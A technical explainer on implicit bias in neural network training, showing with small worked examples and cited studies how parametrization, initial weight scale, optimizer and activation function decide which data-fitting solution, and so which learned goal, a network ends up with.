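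In a deep network, the curvature and the learning coefficient can both differ between solutions. A forecaster could train one network on levels that reward only coins and another on levels that reward only reaching the right-hand end, then measure both quantities for each network on the original levels, where the two goals coincide. Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour the solution with the lower coefficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

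## How one linear model learns different weights in two parametrizations

A flatness score describes a solution that training has already found. To predict which solution training will find, we have to follow the training method, and a linear model with two weights is small enough to do this exactly. The example below shows operation (c) from the opening section, which changes only which numbers gradient descent adjusts and keeps the training data and the available functions the same. Both resulting learners fit their training data perfectly, but they make opposite choices between the same two objects.

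### One constraint and two preferences

A learner gives an object with features x₁ and x₂ the value w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it takes whichever object has the higher value. It trains on a single object, which has features (1, 2) and a correct value of 2. Any weights that satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 2

therefore fit perfectly. The pair (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest L2 norm of all of them. The pair (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm, because its absolute values add up to 1 and those of (0.4, 0.8) add up to 1.2.

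After training, the learner chooses between object A, with features (3, 0), and object B, with features (0, 1). With weights (0.4, 0.8), A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 0.8, so the learner takes A. With weights (0, 1), A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so it takes B. If goals are defined by behaviour, these are two different goals, even though both sets of weights give the training object the same value.

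### Why plain gradient descent finds the L2 solution

Let r be the error on the training object, w₁ + 2w₂ − 2, and let the loss be ½r². The gradient is (r, 2r), so each step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. Starting from zero, the weights stay on the line w₂ = 2w₁, which meets the line of zero error, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, at (0.4, 0.8). The two lines are perpendicular, so this is the closest point to zero that fits the training object.

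This is the L2 preference mentioned in the opening section. *How to induce regularization in linear models* (Chou, Maly and Stöger, 2023) states it for linear regression in general, provided the steps are small enough. The loss contains no penalty for large weights, but gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the training predictions, so their component in that direction keeps its starting value. Training that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.2, 0.4), the nearest weights that fit the data, which gives A a value of 3.6.

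### Writing each weight as u² − v²

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, w = u² − v². Any real number can be written this way, so the model can compute the same linear functions as before. All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so both weights start at zero whatever α is, and the untrained learner gives every object a value of zero.

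With very small steps, training proceeds as follows:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient for u is 2u times the gradient for w, and the gradient for v is −2v times it. Each number therefore changes in proportion to its own size. When u grows, v shrinks, and their product stays at α².
2. The weight w moves 4(u² + v²) times as fast as it would under plain gradient descent with the same error. Because uv = α², this factor equals 4√(w² + 4α⁴).
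3. Adding up the movement gives w₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν), where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. The number ν rises from zero until the weights satisfy the constraint.

The final weights depend on the starting scale α because of the factor in step 2. If α is large, the factor is nearly the same for both weights, so they move in the ratio 1 to 2 and end close to (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, the factor is about 4|w| once a weight has begun to grow, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. w₂ has the larger gradient, so it grows faster at first and ends up fitting the training object almost alone.

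| Start α | Learned weights | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.03 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.29 | 0.95 | B |
| 0.357 | (0.286, 0.857) | 0.86 | 0.86 | Tie |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 1.18 | 0.80 | A |
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 1.20 | 0.80 | A |

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, among all the weights that fit, training finds the ones that minimize

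Q(w) = α² · [q(w₁/α²) + q(w₂/α²)], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q behaves like the squared L2 norm when α is large. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and Q approaches a multiple of the L1 norm as α shrinks.

As α shrinks, the learned weights can approach the L1 solution extremely slowly. In the example, w₁ falls roughly in proportion to α because the training object has twice as much of the second feature as of the first. If its features were (1, 1.1) and its correct value 1.1, the L1 solution would still be (0, 1), but training with α = 0.01 would give weights of about (0.32, 0.71). Reducing w₁ to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues show that some problems need an exponentially small α to approximate the L1 solution, whereas a moderately large α is enough to approximate the L2 solution. They suggest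 that this is one reason experimenters have found it hard to demonstrate the small-α limit.

The features don't have to start at the same value either. If their starting values keep a fixed ratio as they all shrink toward zero, the limit is still the L1 solution. But *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* shows that making the starting values very unequal amounts to choosing a separate penalty for each feature. Its model writes each weight as a single square. If the first feature's parameter starts at 0.0067 and the second's at 0.0000003, the learned weights are about (2, 0). The trained learner then values object A at 6 and object B at almost nothing, although it valued both close to zero before training.

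Engineers can also change the formula for the weights while still starting them small. Chou and colleagues use w = sign(z)·|z|^(2/p) and show that, for any p between 1 and 2, training then approximately minimizes the Lp norm of the weights (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values). With p = 1.8, the exponent 2/p is 1.11, the learned weights in the example are (0.35, 0.83), and the learner takes A. With p = 1.5, the exponent is 1.33, the weights are (0.22, 0.89), and the learner takes B.

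This is close to the best case for forecasting. The measure Q depends only on the parametrization and the starting values, both known before training, and it correctly predicts which weights the model learns. Knowing only that the model is linear and that training favours "small" weights would not have been enough to make this prediction. Inspecting the untrained model's behaviour would not have helped, because every row of the table starts from the same function.

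### The general account by mirror descent

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* explains all these cases together. Let w = G(x), where x stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to x. When x follows its own gradient in very small steps, w moves according to

dw/dt = −J Jᵀ ∇L(w)

In the original coordinates, J Jᵀ is the identity matrix, so w follows the ordinary gradient. In the u² − v² model, J Jᵀ is a diagonal matrix that contains the factors from step 2. The parametrization therefore acts as a metric on the weights, in which the same change in w is shorter in directions where J Jᵀ is large.

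*Mirror descent* is an older method that takes a convex function R, applies the gradient step to ∇R(w) instead of to w, and converts the result back into weights. When the steps are very small, this multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of R's matrix of second derivatives. If J Jᵀ equals that inverse all along the path, gradient descent on x is mirror descent on w. If the loss also depends only on the model's linear predictions and training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest R. R depends on the parametrization and the starting point but not on the data. For the original coordinates, starting at zero, R is half the squared L2 norm, and for u² − v² it is Q up to a constant factor.

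The theorem's main condition is that the parametrization is *commuting*, which means that moving x along the gradient of one weight and then along the gradient of another ends at the same point in either order. This holds if every weight has its own parameters, as in all the examples so far. J must also have full rank, which means small changes in x can move w in any direction.

A model that computes a weight matrix as UUᵀ violates the commuting condition, because each entry of U affects several entries of UUᵀ. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* proves that no function R can describe gradient descent in that model for every starting point and every loss. It also cites an example where training seems to reach the matrix with the lowest rank (the fewest independent rows) rather than the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm.

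There is also a converse theorem that, for every suitable convex function R, some parametrization makes gradient descent behave like mirror descent with R. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) addresses the related design problem of finding a parametrization under which noisy training favours a chosen predictor without an explicit penalty. The claim that training prefers simple solutions is therefore weak unless it specifies the parametrization, because a different one could make almost any of these convex functions the measure of simplicity.

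### Weight decay on factored weights

Explicit penalties depend on the parametrization too. Suppose a model computes a weight as a product, w = ab, and weight decay penalizes a² + b². Many pairs give the same product, and the cheapest has |a| = |b| = √|w|, because

a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| = 2|w|

An L2 penalty on the two factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product. In the example, weight decay applied directly to the weights gives a penalty of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8 for (0.4, 0.8) and 1 for (0, 1), so it favours the learner that takes A. Applied to the factors, it gives a minimum penalty of 2.4 for (0.4, 0.8) and 2 for (0, 1), so it favours the learner that takes B. An engineer could switch parametrizations without changing the line of code that sets the penalty.

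With D factors, the minimum weight-decay penalty for producing w is D·|w|^(2/D). For three factors, the penalty for a weight of 8 is only four times that for a weight of 1, so weight decay favours a few large weights even more than L1 does. The implicit bias of gradient descent differs here. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, gradient descent on the squared error from a small start approaches the L1 solution for D-th-power versions of their model at every depth from two upwards.

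They also show that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not always towards the fit closest to the starting parameters. In the u² − v² model, training finds the closest fit in the limits of very large and very small α. Between these limits, it minimizes a different function from the distance to the starting parameters.

### What natural gradient would keep fixed

Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric from the previous section by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. If the steps are very small, the learned function follows the same path whether training adjusts w or u and v, as long as J keeps full rank and the calculation leaves out changes to u and v that don't change w.

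But the Fisher matrix also depends on the inputs used to compute it. If the output has normally distributed noise with variance 1, the training object alone gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). This matrix has no inverse because it assigns zero length to the direction (2, −1), along which the training prediction doesn't change. The two solutions, (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8), differ only along this direction, so the matrix gives no basis for choosing between them.

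The engineer can instead compute the matrix from a wider set of reference inputs. If the two features are uncorrelated in those inputs and each has a mean square of 1, natural gradient descent from zero reaches (0.4, 0.8) in either parametrization, and the learner takes A. If the first feature has a mean square of 4, natural gradient descent reaches about (0.12, 0.94), and the learner takes B. The choice now depends on the reference inputs rather than the parametrization.

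The method also takes a lot of computation, because the Fisher matrix of a network with a billion weights has a billion billion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate the matrix. Both this approximation and the use of ordinary-sized steps generally preserve only part of the invariance.

### Changing only the optimizer

Most large neural networks train with Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In the example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. The division cancels this factor of two, so both weights move by equal amounts if we ignore the small constant Adam adds to prevent division by zero. Starting from zero, they reach (⅔, ⅔), the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible.

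Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that training adjusts

p = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and q = (w₂ − w₁)/√2

The gradient for p is always three times the gradient for q. Adam cancels this factor as well and moves p and q equally. Since w₁ = (p − q)/√2, w₁ stays at zero, and the weights end at (0, 1).

| Method, starting from zero | Learned weights | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
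| Gradient descent, original or rotated axes | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Adam, original axes | (⅔, ⅔) | 2 | 0.67 | A |
| Adam, axes rotated by 45 degrees | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | B |

Gradient descent gives the same result on both sets of axes because rotating the axes rotates the gradient by the same angle. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimizer rotation equivariant if rotating the parameter space simply rotates the optimizer's path, and it attributes Adam's lack of this property to its element-by-element division. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) shows that merely reordering the weights does not change Adam's behavior. Changing a weight's units affects both methods. Replacing θ with ψ = 10θ slows that weight a hundredfold under gradient descent, as calculated in the opening section,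 and about tenfold under Adam.

### Simple and rich solutions

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the features a small ReLU network learns under gradient descent and Adam. Their artificial data have one class in a cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best possible boundary is bent. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps learns a straight boundary that uses only horizontal position. A simplified Adam, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, learns a bent boundary that uses both dimensions. In one of their runs with ordinary Adam, the bent boundary raised test accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

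The gap was much larger when a simple feature stopped being reliable. In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the patch colours at test time, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) got 66.6 percent right and the one trained with Adam got 86 percent. In another task, which used artificial yes-or-no features, a simple feature usually matched the label and a complex rule always did. At nearly equal training loss, the network trained with Adam reached 97.9 percent test accuracy and the one trained with SGD reached 89.6 percent.

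Adam's advantage over SGD is sometimes only partial. In a third task, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95 percent of the time. On the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam, so both networks relied mainly on the digit. But both had also learned something about vehicles, since retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the worst-combination accuracy to 71.0 percent with SGD and 84.7 percent with Adam.

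DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that whether Adam prefers richer features than SGD depends on the choice of axes. They rotated the same three clusters by π/32, which is less than six degrees. Gradient descent's straight boundary rotated with the data. Adam's boundary became straight as well, and it lay farther from the best possible boundary than gradient descent's did. For the sign-based version of Adam, they prove that for any rotation up to 45 degrees there are such cluster data on which the boundary always lands on the same line, x₁ = −x₂.

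DePavia and colleagues can restore the bent boundary by first changing the axes used for the parameters. They sample gradients at random weights, estimate how the gradient's entries vary together, and use the main directions of variation as the new axes. The result then doesn't depend on how the data is rotated, but the method requires estimating a p × p matrix for p parameters. In their experiments, it also needed a constant of 3.0 in Adam's denominator, much larger than the usual 0.00000001.

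To predict that an Adam-trained network will use the richer feature, we therefore need to know how the input encodes that feature. Pixels and game-state variables have particular axes, and someone could check before training whether a feature lines up with them.

### Equal error, different functions

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested nine optimizers on recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from measurements that many other matrices also fit. The model was a product of two matrices, and each optimizer ran until it fitted the measurements almost exactly. Singh had predicted that the four methods whose path rotates with the axes would recover the matrix better than the five that treat each coordinate separately. With each method at its best step size, the worst run in the first group had a relative error of 0.313, and the best run in the second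 had 0.337.

To isolate the cause, Singh gradually replaced Adam's per-coordinate step sizes with a single shared one, and the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201. But rotation equivariance alone doesn't determine how well a method recovers the matrix. A rotation-equivariant method that boosted small components of the matrix too much had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. A sign-based method, which isn't rotation-equivariant, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough.

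The same effect appears inside transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers use two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both in a matching way, another instance of operation (b), leaves the network's function unchanged. When Singh trained pairs of networks that differed only by such a rotation, gradient descent kept them practically identical. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56 percent.

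In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in forecasts of how much share prices will fluctuate. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. In the strictest test, all three optimizers started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, all except Adam against Muon on a transformer, the predictions from two optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of a single optimizer. These predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 percent. The researchers tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each optimizer, so the experiment compares whole training configurations rather than the optimizers alone.

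Two optimizers may look different only because one has got further in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, controlled for this by comparing runs at the same training loss. They varied the exponent on Adam's denominator, which moves the method gradually from SGD with momentum to Adam. In their controlled tasks, matching the losses removed most of the effect of step size, but the exponent still changed how strongly training updated different coordinates. On photographs in 100 classes, the exponent also changed which images were hard for the network. A larger exponent lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on those with the highest loss.

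The results for language models are less clear. *Nexus* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, during pretraining. At equal pretraining loss, the two had about the same average loss on downstream tasks, and the paper finds no favourable implicit bias in Muon. This is evidence against large differences in overall quality between the two optimizers, but the models may still have learned different functions. In the share-price experiments, the learned functions differed even though the average error was nearly equal.

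Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. They also say that the optimizer limits which functions a network can learn in practice, so the range of functions an architecture can represent in theory may be misleading. In one of their examples, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, forgot less than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a tested method. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports their claim that the optimizer matters, but it doesn't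 help much in predicting what a given optimizer will do on a new task.

### From linear models to deep networks

The exact formulas don't carry over to deep networks in general. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, survey cases where gradient methods provably find a minimum-norm fit, all of which involve linear functions and convex losses. Chou and colleagues say that a rigorous analysis for general networks seems beyond current techniques. Two weight matrices in a row are enough to break the commuting condition, even without ReLUs.

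In one regime, called the kernel or lazy regime, a deep network does behave like a linear model. If the initial weights are large enough, a small relative change in them can fit the data. The network then acts like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight at the start. Training finds the fit closest to the starting point in a norm that a forecaster can calculate from those derivatives before training, just as a large α leads to the L2 solution in the example.

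But these features stay fixed during training, and much of the interest in deep networks is in how they learn features. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a theorem for the lazy regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how they learn features. Deep networks leave this regime when their initial weights are small, and no counterpart of Q is known for them in general.

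Woodworth and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights, the depth and the width matter in both settings. Smaller starting weights move a network away from the kernel regime. In their linear models, deeper models make the transition to the L1 solution much more quickly, and wider models need smaller starting weights to reach it. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting weights put the network at the edge of the kernel regime, so neither the large-start nor the small-start limit reliably predicts what such a network will learn. In the two-weight example, the learner switched from A to B between those limits.

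## What randomly initialized networks treat as simple

Researchers can measure which functions a deep network's weights tend to produce before training, although no formula like Q predicts what the network will learn. They fix an architecture, draw all the weights at random, and record the output for every input of interest. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of a prior over functions, P(f), the probability that random weights compute f. This resembles Solomonoff's sampling of random programs, with the network in place of the universal machine and random weights in place of coin tosses.

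Suppose training did nothing except discard the functions that don't fit the training data S. A function that fits would then have probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. In that case, the prior would decide what the network does wherever the data leave its behaviour open.

### An example with two weights

A very small learner shows how this works on the task from the no-free-lunch example, which is to decide whether a place in a CoinRun level is the target. It accepts the place if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, where x₁ is 1 for a coin, x₂ is 1 for the right-hand end, and each is otherwise 0. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, it can compute six functions:

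| Weights | Places the learner accepts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Coin or right-hand end | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative but smaller in size | Coin | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative but smaller in size | Right-hand end | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | Coin, unless at the right-hand end | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | Right-hand end, unless it has a coin | 1/8 |
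| Both negative | None | 1/4 |

As before, targets in training have both features and other places have neither, so only the first three functions fit the training data. Their probabilities add up to 1/2. So of the random learners that fit, half accept either feature, a quarter follow the coin and a quarter follow the right-hand end.

The learner accepts none, one, two or three of the four kinds of place with equal probability. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies this pattern in single-layer networks with more inputs. Few functions give nearly all inputs the same answer and many split the inputs evenly, so a lopsided function is on average more probable than a balanced one. The paper also proves that, in the limit of infinite width, this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers.

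### Counting functions of seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) randomly sampled the parameters of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

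Some functions came up repeatedly in the experiment. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1 percent. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude across all the functions. This estimate relies on extending the curve far beyond the data, since ten billion draws cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

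To score complexity, they used a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which reads through the string and counts the distinct patterns it needs to store. All the high-probability functions had low scores. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and with how rarely its output changes when one input changes. The results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory,

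P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity score and a and b are constants for the network. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased. It also sets only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be very improbable.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023) gives an example with five binary inputs. The rule "copy the fourth input" produces the string 0011 repeated eight times, and the rule "output 1 if the last two inputs agree" produces 1001 repeated eight times. Both strings are highly compressible, but the second never appeared in a hundred million random initializations. Networks trained on half of the 32 input combinations also generalized less well on the second rule. They did worse than guessing on parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even. But with seven inputs and 100 training examples, networks learned both the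 agreement rule and parity.

The complexity score also depends on a convention, the order in which the inputs are listed. Mingard and colleagues use ascending binary order and note that a more complicated order would change the scores. It would not change how often random weights compute each function, so the prior can be defined without a measure of simplicity. Such a measure is needed only to claim that probable functions are simple.

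### Where parametrization enters

Valle Pérez and colleagues write the prior as the probability, under the weight distribution, of the set of all weights that compute f. This probability stays the same when a ReLU network is rescaled, because rescaling moves the network to another point in the same set. It also stays the same when the weights are described in new coordinates, provided the analyst converts the weight distribution too. Many flatness measures change in both cases.

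In the two-weight example, let w₁ = 3v. If v has a third of the spread that w₁ had, each function's probability stays the same. But an engineer who uses v as the parameter might well draw it from the same distribution as w₂, which triples the spread of w₁. The probability of the coin rule then rises from 0.125 to about 0.20, and the probability of the right-hand-end rule falls to about 0.05. Among learners that fit the training data, 40 percent now follow the coin and 10 percent follow the right-hand end.

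*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this with choosing random points in the plane, where drawing horizontal and vertical position uniformly gives a different distribution from drawing distance and angle uniformly. As with indifference over θ or √θ, "draw the weights uniformly" is incomplete until someone states which numbers count as the weights.

A forecaster can usually look up the distribution of a network's initial weights, because the training code has to specify it. The exact choice sometimes matters little. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried normal and uniform distributions with several variances and found very small effects on the overall curve of probabilities. But their network used ReLUs, and the same isn't true of every activation function (the rule each unit applies to its incoming signal).

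### Raising the weight scale

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, which squash any signal into the range from −1 to 1. They drew a hundred million sets of weights at each of several weight scales from 1 to 8. As the scale rose, the bias towards simple functions weakened in these networks but barely changed in ReLU networks.

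In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a positive number, so the network still classifies every input the same way. In a tanh network, larger weights push units from the sloping middle of their range to its flat ends, which makes each unit act more like a switch. Over many layers, two similar inputs can then end up with unrelated outputs, which is known as the chaotic regime. The 2023 version of the paper proves that with infinite width, depth and weight scale, the outputs for different inputs become independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so every function on m inputs has probability 2^(−m). This is the uniform prior that the no-free-lunch theorems average over, and under it, training examples would give the network no information about other inputs.

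Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, networks with a weight scale of 8 made many more errors than networks with a scale of 1. The scale-8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the most common function at a scale of 1 was usually simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. Tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs also did worse with a larger weight scale.

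These experiments changed the prior while keeping the architecture and training method fixed, so they are better evidence that the prior matters than a correlation at a single setting would be. They also show that a forecast needs more information about a network than that it uses tanh activations.

### Probable functions and typical networks

Informal summaries of this research often say that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. This can mean either that each simple function is more probable than each complex one, or that a random network will probably compute a simple function. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Suppose one simple function has a probability of 1 percent and 99 million complex functions share the other 99 percent equally. The simple function is then a million times as probable as any complex one, but 99 percent of random networks compute a complex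 function.

The numbers for real networks are similarly lopsided, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues estimate that, at a weight scale of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That is a huge bias by the first definition, yet random networks at this scale nearly always compute complex functions.

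At a scale of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions grows with K at about the same rate, so the total probability at each level of complexity is nearly the same. If individual probabilities fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions of complexity 100 would be about a thousand times as likely in total as functions of complexity zero. So even at a scale of 1, a random network isn't especially likely to be simple by this measure, although it is far more likely to be simple than a function picked uniformly at random.

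The second claim can also hold with a different measure and other architectures. Teney and colleagues plotted the outputs of random ReLU networks over a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the outputs varied. Nearly all the networks had low complexity.

The argument from random networks to trained ones can also be circular. If training picks functions in proportion to the prior, and trained networks usually end up with simple functions, then the prior favours simple functions among those that fit the training data. But a prior inferred this way isn't independent evidence that trained networks find simple functions, because the inference already assumes they do. The Boolean experiments avoid this problem by measuring the prior and the trained networks separately.

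### Changing the activation function

Teney and colleagues sampled random networks with many different components and measured their complexity in three ways. Networks with ReLUs or similar activations, such as GELU, tend to have low complexity. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rises steeply as the weights grow or layers are added. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep complexity low at any depth. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard range, removes most of the effect of the weight scale. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raises complexity, while the network's width has no effect on it.

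They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose weights directly set the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves, from slow to fast. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. The simplicity bias therefore depends on the parametrization, and a model can be trainable without it.

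If the activation function controls the bias, changing it should help on tasks whose solutions aren't simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this by learning the activation function from data. They built the function from straight lines joining about 50 points and learned the height of each point. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data.

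On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a function very similar to GELU, which engineers already use. The learned activations clearly beat ReLU when the same networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing a label. On 16 datasets of tabular records, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which often do better on such data. On addition with a fixed modulus, where the sum wraps around as on a clock face, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast. In the non-image tasks, the better networks generally computed more complex functions.

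Their experiment on ambiguous images comes closest to the question of learned goals. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. With ReLUs, the network relied entirely on the digit. On test images where only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 percent expected by chance. An activation function optimized for the photographs made the network rely more on them, even though the training images were the same. This effect was partial, since networks trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

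The researchers found that activation function by scoring candidates on images where only the photograph predicted the label. The experiment shows that the activation function can change which feature a network uses. But because those images already separate the two features, the experiment doesn't give a way to predict the choice from the ambiguous data alone. Complexity scores may not be enough to predict it either. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even when their complexity scores were equal.

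### Whether training follows the prior

Engineers train networks with gradient methods, not by drawing random weights until some fit, so the prior predicts trained behaviour only if gradient training picks functions roughly in proportion to it. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated this as an assumption and found that the prior and the training results agreed fairly closely for individual functions in their small network. They tested Adam and a variant of SGD because plain SGD failed to fit the training data.

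*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested the assumption on a larger scale. For each set-up, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random weights, stopped each one when it first classified all the training data correctly, and counted how often each function appeared on the test inputs. They report that these frequencies agreed "to first order" with the Bayesian prediction across many datasets and architectures.

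In their own Boolean experiments, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks by multiplying the share of random networks at each complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit a random training set. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The predictions matched the main trends in a thousand training runs, for both weight scales and for targets of different complexity.

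This is good evidence about overall complexity but weaker evidence about specific goals. The test doesn't distinguish between two functions with the same complexity score, even if one follows coins and the other follows walls. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, agreement to first order can also hide a tenfold difference in probability between two particular functions, which would be enough to reverse a forecast.

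The two-weight learner shows how the assumption can fail. If gradient descent trains it to output exactly 1 for a place with both features, every step changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. The table gives the rule the learner learns when its starting weights are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of starting weights | Coin or right-hand end | Coin | Right-hand end |
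|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Prior among functions that fit, at any standard deviation | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The prior is the same at every starting scale here, because multiplying both weights by a positive number doesn't change which places the learner accepts. The scale does affect the result of gradient descent, which matches the prior at a standard deviation of 1 but not at 0.1 or 10.

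In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the strongest version of the assumption, that training samples weights exactly as Bayes' rule would, to be probably false for real networks. A version of SGD with added noise would sample weights this way in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the initial distribution, even if the optimizer is more likely to reach some parts of the region than others.

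Adam may often generalize worse than SGD because it partly corrects for the uneven mapping from weights to functions. If simple functions occupy more of weight space, this correction weakens the bias toward them. This explanation fits Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam learns richer features, although DePavia and colleagues' rotation experiments show that the effect depends on the axes.

### The share of weight space around a trained network

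Randomly sampling a language model's weights would never produce the trained function, so Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and estimate how much of the initial distribution's probability falls on nearby weights that give almost identical behaviour. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained network's predictions and the nearby network's, averaged over a set of inputs.

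Their method works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space and move away from the trained weights until the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Call the distance r.
2. Repeat this for other directions. With n weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ.
3. Adjust the calculation for the initial distribution, so that the result is a probability rather than a volume.

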